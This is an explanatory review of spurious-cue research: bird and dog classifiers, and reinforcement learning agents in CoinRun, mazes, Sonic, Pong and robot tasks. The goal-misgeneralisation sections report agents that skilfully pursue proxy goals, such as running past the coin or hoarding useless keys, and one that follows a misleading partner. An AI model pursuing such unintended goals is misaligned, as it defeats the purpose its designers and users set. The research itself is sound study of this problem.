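Ordinary training has no penalty, so it produces a classifier that relies on the ground. When λ is above about 6, the shape has the lower total. The developer has to record which country each picture came from, but doesn't have to identify the spurious feature. If the ground matched the animal 95% of the time in both countries, however, the penalty would be zero for both features and the classifier would rely on the ground again.

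Results on images have been weaker. *Segment to Recognize Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) reproduces a comparison on Spawrious in which invariant risk minimisation scored 75.5%, ordinary training 77.5% and group DRO 80.6%.

### Swapping the background

Another approach breaks the correlation by editing the training pictures. In Roder and Schweighofer's method, a small network first learns to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 pictures in which someone has marked the squares of a coarse grid that contain the bird. An image generator then fills the hole each bird leaves. During the classifier's training, the program slightly changes each bird's size, position and angle and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

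The quality of the filling matters little, since replacing the generator with a plain patch in the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Marking the whole bird matters more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the marked squares left out the birds' edges, probably because pieces of bird then stayed in the backgrounds.

Background swapping has a big advantage over methods that need exceptions in the training data, because it can create them. Roder and Schweighofer removed all waterbirds on land and all landbirds on water from the training set. Worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% with ordinary training, 27.6% with group DRO and 15.1% with last-layer retraining, since no weighting can help a group with no examples. With background swapping, it was 92.2%.

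The developer still has to know that the background is the problem. Alavi tried to automate that step too. The program compares images that a network misclassifies with images it classifies correctly and confidently, and uses a language model to generate possible differences between them. An image editor changes the suspected feature, and the program checks whether the network's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, the program correctly identified the background as the problem. Worst-group accuracy reached 93.5% with exact background swaps, but only 80.0% with generated edits. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type.

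Editing can also make the classifier worse. If an edit replaces a waterbird with a landbird but keeps the old label, the network learns to ignore the bird. Alavi deliberately added such errors to the version of Waterbirds with two misleading cues. With only the background corrected, errors in 5% of the edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Finding the animal before naming it

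An alternative to changing the training pictures is to locate the object first and then classify it. This was impractical for most tasks until general models could find objects in almost any picture. In the 2024 method by Janouskova and colleagues, one such model finds the dog in a Spawrious picture, another traces its outline, and a classifier receives only the part inside the outline. With the standard network for this test, accuracy rose from 48.6% on whole pictures to 94.4%. A classifier given only the backgrounds scored 5.4%, far below chance, because the test backgrounds had appeared with other breeds in training.

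The method from 2025 keeps the whole picture as a second opinion. A detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a score w for how much it looks like a complete object. The classifier names the contents of each box with confidence p, and the program selects the box with the highest product of w and p. It also classifies the whole picture, with confidence p_full. It accepts the answer for the selected box if

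w × p > w_max × p_full

where w_max is the highest object score in the picture. Otherwise it uses the answer for the whole picture.

In one example, CLIP labelled a cropped car a plug with 46% confidence and the whole picture a car with 80% confidence. In another, it labelled a cropped apple an apple with 99% confidence and the whole picture a tennis ball with 89% confidence. If the selected box also has the highest object score, w cancels out and the rule picks the label with the higher confidence, which is correct in both examples.

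### Results on Waterbirds

Two comparisons from 2026 tested several of these methods on Waterbirds with the same type of pretrained network. The table shows worst-group accuracy. For the last column, the training set contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

| Method | Extra information | Alavi | Roder and Schweighofer | No exceptions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.1% | 74.9% | 33.4% |
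| Group DRO | Group labels for all training images | 86.3% | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a balanced set | 92.2% | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | Rough outlines in 287 images | – | over 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Exact background swaps | Separate images of birds and backgrounds | 94.0% | – | – |
| Generated edits | No group labels | 80.0% | – | – |

The two comparisons agree fairly well, but figures from different papers often don't. Ordinary training scored 60.0% in the original Waterbirds experiment and 74% to 75% in these two comparisons. In 2025, Janouskova and colleagues used a corrected version of the dataset and got 88.5% from whole pictures and 92.1% after cropping to the bird. The dataset version and training settings can therefore affect the score as much as the method does.

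Group labels are very useful when they exist. Last-layer retraining needs them for only a modest number of images and does better than group DRO, which needs them for every training image. For a new problem, however, outlining the animals in a few hundred photographs may be easier than finding enough photographs of animals outside their usual surroundings.

### Did the special methods just have better tuning?

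In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, released DomainBed, a shared test for methods meant to work in new environments. When every method used the same networks and had the same opportunity for tuning, ordinary training matched the special methods. One of the test's datasets came from the camera traps that Beery and colleagues had used.

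Some later results support this. Some versions of Spawrious link pairs of breeds to pairs of settings, with no exceptions in the training data. On the three difficulty levels of these versions, Roder and Schweighofer measured worst-group accuracies of 81.1%, 50.7% and 51.3% for ordinary training, and 77.6%, 47.3% and 47.1% for group DRO. Last-layer retraining also did worse than ordinary training on all three levels.

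A network's starting parameters can also matter more than the training method. In 2024, Janouskova and colleagues trained the same network architecture on Spawrious from each of two sets of pretrained parameters. With ordinary training, it scored 48.6% from one set and 87.3% from the other. These were single runs, but the difference is larger than the gain from most special training methods.

Still, DomainBed gave the methods the environment each picture came from and measured average accuracy in a new environment, so it did not test whether labels for the spurious feature help. The Waterbirds comparisons give some methods labels for the background and measure accuracy on the worst group, where group DRO and last-layer retraining beat ordinary training by 7 to 18 points. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that simply balancing the groups is also competitive when labels exist, which suggests that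 most of the benefit comes from the labels rather than the algorithm.

A proof cited by Alavi gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Two different causal explanations can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature is reliable. Without outside information, no algorithm can determine which explanation is correct.

### The Whac-A-Mole problem

Pictures usually contain more than one spurious feature. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to see what happens when a method suppresses only one. A network has to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car is pasted onto a city or country background, beside a city or country object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25%.

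The table shows how many points of accuracy each method loses, compared with its accuracy on pictures in the training proportions.

| Method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
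| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for the background only, group DRO made the network much less dependent on the background but more than twice as sensitive to a misleading object. Using labels for the object instead made the network less sensitive to the object but more dependent on the background. Li and colleagues named this problem after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

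Methods that guess the groups without labels had similar trouble. Some train a network briefly and assume that its mistakes are the exceptions. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background, so correcting its mistakes increased reliance on the object. After two passes, it relied on both cues about equally, and the correction increased reliance on the background.

Li and colleagues report the same effect on ImageNet. Repainting the training pictures in random styles, to reduce reliance on texture, increased the benefit of a watermark for recognising cartons from 30 to 36 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the six-point increase amounts to three of the 50 carton pictures. The UrbanCars results are much clearer.

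Alavi offers a simple explanation. In a linear model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the score for the right answer if it matches the label, and subtracts that amount if it doesn't. Suppose the car is worth 1, the background 3 and the nearby object 2. A city car on a city street beside a cow scores 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so the model gets it right. Once training removes the background's influence, the background no longer offsets the cow, so the score falls to 1 − 2 = −1 and the model gets it wrong.

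When both cues are misleading, the score rises from 1 − 3 − 2 = −4 to 1 − 2 = −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a cue's influence can hurt particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. The UrbanCars table is consistent with this, because group DRO reduced the loss in the last column even with only one kind of label. So are the results from Alavi's version of Waterbirds with a watermark, where correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting for both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

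Li and colleagues' proposed remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, such as swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the layers' answers accordingly. The method did well on both cues without group labels, but the developers had to know which cues to edit.

### When the background is useful

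Context can also be good evidence. In the invented cow dataset, a classifier that ignores the ground gets 30 fewer pictures right per 1,000, and it would also lose accuracy in any real setting where cows mostly stand on grass. Janouskova and colleagues object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background spurious. They give the example of a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden, so the surroundings help to identify it. They also cite a study of ImageNet in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the pictures that an object-only classifier got wrong.

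Backgrounds can help identify fungi, because many species grow only in certain places. When Janouskova and colleagues cropped photographs to the specimen, the accuracy of BioCLIP, a model for recognising species, fell from 18.6% to 13.6%. Part of the drop may come from poor cropping, since fungi are hard to locate. Combining the crop with the whole picture raised accuracy to 18.8%.

The same combination worked for most of the other tests. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, SigLIP2 scored 82.1% on whole pictures, 77.2% on crops and 82.4% with both. On CounterAnimal's rare backgrounds, it scored 82.4%, 83.0% and 84.3%. But adding the whole picture can still lower accuracy when the background is thoroughly misleading. On Spawrious, a small network scored 94.3% on cropped dogs and 83.0% when it also used the whole picture.

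Context may help a classifier for the wrong reason. Janouskova and colleagues (2024) show a mushroom that a classifier identified correctly and confidently from the background alone. The background included a hand, and the training set contained a photograph of the same species taken from almost the same viewpoint in a different year. They advise against eating a mushroom that a classifier has identified only from its background.

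## How was a reinforcement learning agent shown to pursue the wrong goal?

In June 2021, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues compared a set of game-playing agents to an image classifier that recognises cows in Alpine pastures but misses one on sand. They had rewarded each agent for achieving exactly the intended goal, such as reaching a coin. During training, however, that goal coincided with another, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers separated the two, the agents still moved skilfully but mostly pursued the unintended goal.

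The work appeared at a conference in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. The intended goal is what the training reward is given for, such as reaching the coin, and a proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training. "Goal" here describes only behaviour, so an agent that reliably goes to the right-hand end of every level has that goal, whatever its network computes.

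An agent that runs past the coin scores poorly even though its reward was well chosen. This differs from the failure of the Tetris program, which could score well by pausing the game because its reward was badly chosen.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with only the pixels on the screen as input.

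The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignored coins would still touch some of them on its way, so the number it collects has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun*, which comes partly from the company Aligned AI, compares a retrained agent with a simple program that only moves or jumps to the right. With the coin in random places, the agent got it in 59.1% of levels and the program in 55.5%. The agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, which could explain its small lead. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

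Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment ten times, using a different training algorithm and a network with memory. For a cleaner comparison, they tested the agents with the coin visible and with it invisible. The agents earned nearly the same reward either way, so they had probably collected most of their coins by accident.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internal state of CoinRun agents and found signs that it did not encode the coin at all. If so, the agent is more like the network that learned about cats and dogs only from biased pictures than like a pretrained classifier that encodes the bird but gives it too little weight.

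The agent keeps its other skills after the change, which distinguishes pursuing a wrong goal from plain incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked this in several environments by also scoring agents on how well they achieved the proxy goal. Training never used that score, yet agents that did badly on the intended goal still did well on the proxy goal.

### How many counterexamples an agent needs

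Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. If the coin lies somewhere in the middle, an agent earns more by going for it than by running to the end. Such a level is a distinguishing level, because it gives the agent a reason to prefer the intended goal.

Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and higher percentages helped further. The researchers kept a separate count of agents that died or got stuck, so that a lack of skill would not be mistaken for a wrong goal.

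Ordinary training works less well on Waterbirds, even though 5% of its pictures are exceptions. Memorisation may explain some of the difference. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and each requires a long series of decisions, so they are probably much harder to memorise than the far fewer exceptions in Waterbirds.

Agents can learn to pursue the coin even if it appears in only part of the level during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents with the coin at random positions in the last fifth of the level. In the test, those agents collected coins anywhere in the level.

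The result was less encouraging in a second game, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they put it elsewhere in the test, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese at a random place in a region around the corner, and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was already an unreliable guide to where the cheese was.

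One possible reason is that a mouse that goes to the corner is already close to any cheese placed near it, so such cheese is weak evidence against going there. That can't be the whole explanation, because coins confined to the last fifth of a level provided enough variation in CoinRun. The amount of variation an agent needs evidently depends on the game.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

In the coin and cheese experiments, the proxy goal and the intended goal coincided perfectly in training. In a third game, Keys and Chests, the two goals were less closely linked. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and opens chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward.

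The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In a level with three keys and six chests, for instance, each key opens one chest, so the agent should collect all three keys. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In a level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are of no use.

The agent nevertheless took a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This reduces the reward only slightly, because training used a discount factor of 0.999, so a delay of 50 steps lowers the value of the last chest by about 5%. The game also displays the collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures, a more serious mistake because it left chests unopened.

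The agent needs keys to earn its reward, so they are not spurious in quite the same way as the right-hand end of a level, but it had learned to pursue them for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may favour such goals partly because they offer more frequent signs of progress than the intended goal. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

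### Two proxy goals in one agent

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The two share the early layers of one neural network. Langosco and colleagues tested them separately and found that they had learned different proxies.

To test the critic, the researchers collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than anywhere else, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its predictions. Heat maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The heat maps are weaker evidence because they also highlighted enemies and saws, and it was often hard to tell why a region raised or lowered the prediction.

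The actor might have learned to move right, or to move towards the tall wall beside the coin. To find out which, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. If the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, it should have stopped at the wall or returned to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept running right in all of them. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall.

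Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning that their design and training make different solutions easy for them to learn. Their different tasks, neither of which required recognising the coin, suggest how this could happen. The actor only chooses the next action, and moving right was usually a good choice throughout a training level. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, so it helps to recognise when the end is near, and the wall is a reliable sign of that.

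The result also means that even if the critic had learned to value the coin correctly, the actor could still have learned to run to the right.

### Following a misleading partner

Langosco and colleagues designed their levels to cause the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues found another case in an agent that a different team had built to study how agents learn from one another.

The agent moved through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, then disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

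Shah, Varma and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, kept accumulating negative reward, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its observations included the rewards it had just received, so it had enough information to do better. A good policy would have followed the partner to the first wrong sphere, then explored on its own after receiving the negative reward.

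The agent received no reward for following its partner bot. However, its training included an extra task of predicting the bot's position, which may have made the bot an especially easy cue to learn.

In another test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of skill, and it was less harmful than pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this world usually finishes with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that skilfully followed the wrong partner finished well below zero.

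### Yellow gem or red line?

In most of these experiments, the proxy was, or at least seemed, easier to learn than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues tested a case where two cues, colour and shape, each identified the target perfectly in training. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in a maze that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead.

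The agent chose the gem, and therefore colour, in 89% of 102 trials. This figure leaves out trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fit "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent often couldn't see both objects. The game draws its screen at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a 64 by 64 version. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, each square is only two or three pixels across in that version. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about 20%. The 89% is weak evidence of a preference for colour, because the agent may have seen only the gem in many trials.

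The researchers rebuilt the game with mazes of 5 by 5 squares, pure colours and objects that were always visible. They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most of the agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. So the original result wasn't only due to lines disappearing from view.

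When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents switched to preferring the line over the yellow gem, as if they were now choosing by shape.

### Three numbers per pixel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a network receives colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green.

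| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

On a black background, where all three numbers are zero, an agent can find the yellow line using either the red numbers or the green ones. To an agent that uses only the green numbers, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, a yellow gem is equally bright but has a different shape, and a red line is invisible. This agent should prefer the green line to the yellow gem, and the yellow gem to the red line. A human observer would conclude that it cared about shape when it chose the green line and about colour when it chose the yellow gem, although it used the same rule both times. An agent that uses only the red numbers should have the opposite preferences.

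To test this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The agents that had a preference between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly. As predicted, agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Differences in the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

Color doesn't fully explain what the agents pursued. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line against black, so only the image's red channel could have helped them find it. To an agent using only that channel, a yellow line should look just like the red one. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and Ramanauskas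 and Şimşek don't know why.

The textured backgrounds of the original game may explain why its agents so often chose the gem over the red line. The textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which could make a target easier to find in one color channel than in another. On black backgrounds, tests with a red line and tests with a green line gave much more similar results.

The random seed alone could produce very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained with the same procedure and reward to find a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. A developer who had trained only that agent could not have known from its training score that it was unusual.

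### Twelve coloured shapes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared colour and shape with many more objects and usually found that shape was the stronger cue. Their mazes contained 12 different objects: crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, each in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

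The tests used 24 objects, some of which had a new colour (green) or one of two new shapes. Every agent faced every possible pair of objects, which gave 276 test environments, with 100 episodes in each. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first.

Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo rating, the system that chess players use, for each agent. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other:

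P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

For example, if A leads by 200 points, the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. Ratings based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Some features influenced the agents' preferences much more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond instead had a strong preference for red objects and only a weak one for diamonds. Black had the least influence of the training features, probably because the maze walls were also black.

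Brown and Young estimated the strength of each feature with a mathematical model of how training changes preferences. They fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had also seen a second, unrewarded object during training.

| Feature | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four training shapes are stronger than any colour, but the diamond is weaker than both blue and red. So "shape beats colour" is an average over particular shapes and colours, and can be wrong for a given pair.

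### Goals left over from earlier training

Agents that trained on two objects in turn kept preferences they had learned from the first. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.

A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this can happen. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target and then stops. If the target is 10, all values start at zero and all features are equally strong, each increase is split evenly between the object's colour and its shape:

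| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because training on a red cross does nothing to lower them. In the third row, the red cross starts its training with a value of 5 because of its colour. Training adds only 5 more, so the cross shape ends up with 2.5 instead of 5. This agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though it was trained most recently on a cross.

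The real agents showed the same pattern. When agents trained on a red diamond were then trained on a red cross, their preference for red grew stronger, but their preference for crosses was much weaker than in agents trained on the red cross alone. As with gradient starvation in classifiers, a feature that was already enough for the task kept the agents from learning another. The order of training made a clear difference when the two objects shared a feature, as in the last two rows, but not when they shared none.

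Brown and Young tested how much this history matters by predicting the choices of agents they had left out when fitting the model. The full model had an average error of 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The error was 0.207 for a version that used only the last object in training, and 0.155 for one that used all the objects but left out their order. Earlier goals therefore had a substantial effect on later behaviour, but their order explained only a little of the variation.

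Each of these agents used only one random seed, and all used the same network design in the same kind of maze. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed can reverse an agent's preference, the averages over many agents are more reliable than the results for any single agent, such as the one trained on the red diamond.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The size of the objects probably explains some of the disagreement. In Langosco and colleagues' larger mazes, the line and the gem were only two or three pixels across, too small to have much recognisable shape, so an agent had little besides colour to go on. In Brown and Young's mazes, every square measured 16 by 16 pixels. But size can't explain all of the disagreement, because the mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt had squares almost 13 pixels wide, and most agents there still chose the yellow gem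 over the red line.

The colours differed too. Yellow uses two of the three numbers in a pixel, and a red line uses only one of those two, so changing the line's colour could hide it from some agents. Brown and Young's red and blue objects each used a single number. The choice of shapes may also have mattered. If Brown and Young had tested only diamonds, they might have reported that agents usually follow colour rather than shape. Neither of the earlier experiments measured how strong a cue a diagonal line is.

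Brown and Young link their result to earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to sort objects by shape rather than colour. Those findings don't settle why the two experiments had different results, since Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, though of a different design. The experiments also differ in object size, colours, shapes and backgrounds, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the results. Those four features all affect how easily a network can extract a cue from the picture, which Hermann and colleagues call availability in their work on classifiers.

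## Which misleading cues do agents use in games, robotics and tool use?

Game-playing agents have relied on an on-screen clock and on an opponent's paddle. Robots have used the camera angle instead of their instructions to choose a task, and a language model has searched the web because of an irrelevant tag in its prompt. Most of these agents, unlike the one that ran past the coin, seem to pursue the intended goal but rely on the wrong source of information. When that source fails, many of them can no longer do the task.

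### The clock in Sonic

In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, the player runs to the right through a scrolling landscape. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels, rewarded them for horizontal progress, and tested them on 11 new levels. Heat maps highlighted the timer and score in the top left corner, and clouds and textures in the background. All of these indicate progress in a training level. The game unfolds the same way every time, so a timer reading corresponds to a particular point in a practised run, and the scenery moves backwards as Sonic moves forwards.

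An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Training runs differed by about 40 points, so chance probably doesn't explain these gains. But the agents still scored far below 5,000, which suggests that they also relied on other peculiarities of the training levels. (The test runs began at various points in the levels, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.)

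Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. The agent fits details of what it sees that have no bearing on how the game works. They describe an observation as a combination of two parts:

observation = h(f(s), g(s, θ))

Here s is the true state of the game, such as the positions of the characters. The function f displays that state the same way in every level, g displays it in a way that depends on the level θ, for example through the scenery, and h combines the two outputs.

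One study used a simple control problem in which the best action is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state. Both parts of the observation, f and g, contain those numbers. On a single training level, the agent can therefore take a share α of its action from f and the remaining 1 − α from g, and every value of α earns the same reward. Only α = 1 works on other levels, because g presents the state differently there.

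Song and colleagues proved that, in a one-step version of the problem, ordinary training can't remove the part of the learned policy that depends on the level. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs, so four times as many inputs would about double the gap. Deeper or wider networks narrowed it, but larger image classifiers sometimes did worse on rare groups, so the effect of size evidently depends on the task and the training method.

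### Videos behind a simulated robot

Changing the scenery behind an agent while keeping its task the same is the closest counterpart to moving a cow from grass to sand. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) did this with six standard tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or swinging up a pole on a cart. The agents saw only pixels. In the original tasks, the background never changed, and the best methods averaged between 801 and 836 points out of 1,000.

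The researchers then blended video scenes into the background. The top methods lost half their score before the video made up 10% of the blend, whether it was moving or still. The agents coped much better with changes in object colour, and somewhat better with changes in camera position.

This failure resembles the cow on the beach, but its cause is different. These agents had never had to ignore the background. They hadn't learned a false link between it and success, because a background that never changes can't be correlated with reward. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* similarly distinguishes backgrounds that merely change from those that change with the player's progress, such as the clouds in Sonic.

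A degraded camera image can also make an agent fail, even when the scene hasn't changed. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), a robot arm put a cube into a box in all 20 trials with a clear image, but in only 1 of 20 with motion blur. When a network cleaned up the blurred image first, the arm succeeded in 19 of 20.

Stone and colleagues also trained agents with videos playing in the background. As they added more videos, scores on unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off, while scores on the training videos fell. Combining new backgrounds, colours and camera positions lowered scores more than their separate effects would suggest. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) lists average scores of 270 and 343 on the distracting tasks for two methods that scored 836 and 820 on the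 plain ones.

Later methods do much better, often by removing the background before the agent sees it. The system that cleaned up the blurred images scored 797 on a hard test with video backgrounds, compared with 762 for another method. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) describes a method similar to the background swapping used for pictures of birds. During training, the program pastes the robot, the target object and its container onto backgrounds from other scenes.

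Moving scenery can also mislead systems that learn from videos without any record of the actions taken. These systems have to infer the actions from changes between frames, and they can mistake background movement for something the agent did. Fechner, Adnan and Lüth (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, limited this learning to the pixels that show the agent. The resulting policies earned up to 4.97 times the return of an earlier method.

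### The other paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can follow. Each agent takes a list of the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. It then chooses a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers. In Pong, where two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, the tree tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

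This works because the computer opponent is programmed to follow the height of the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

Ordinary agents, which learn from pixels, appeared to play for better reasons, because their heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing, both kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play. The heat maps correctly marked the ball as important but didn't show that the agents relied on seeing the opponent's paddle to return it.

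Hiding the opponent's paddle is an imperfect test because the agents had never seen a screen with only one paddle, which might itself have confused them. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it hits the ball, so its position no longer indicates where the ball is going.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six types of agent that learn from pixels on this version. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. Five types scored between 5 and 20 in the normal game, but between −18 and −13 in this version. The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so agents often, but not always, rely on the opponent's paddle.

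Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem in their own agents by deleting the opponent from the list of named objects that the agents received as input. The retrained agents could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. Giving the agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball also worked. An agent that learns from pixels has no list of objects to edit, but a developer could paint over the opponent's paddle on the screen, as Song and colleagues did with the scoreboard.

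In unmodified Pong, the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can rely on the paddle's position without playing any worse. This correlation holds as long as nobody changes how the opponent moves.

### Making Atari games easier

The frozen opponent is one of more than 224 modifications to 33 Atari games in a collection called HackAtari. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. Most modifications are meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If an agent does worse in an easier game, that suggests a problem with what it learned, because the drop can't be explained by added difficulty as it could in a harder game.

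Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 modifications of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, and most had trained for 200 million frames. The table shows typical scores before and after the change for three of the six types of agent that learn from pixels.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
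| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
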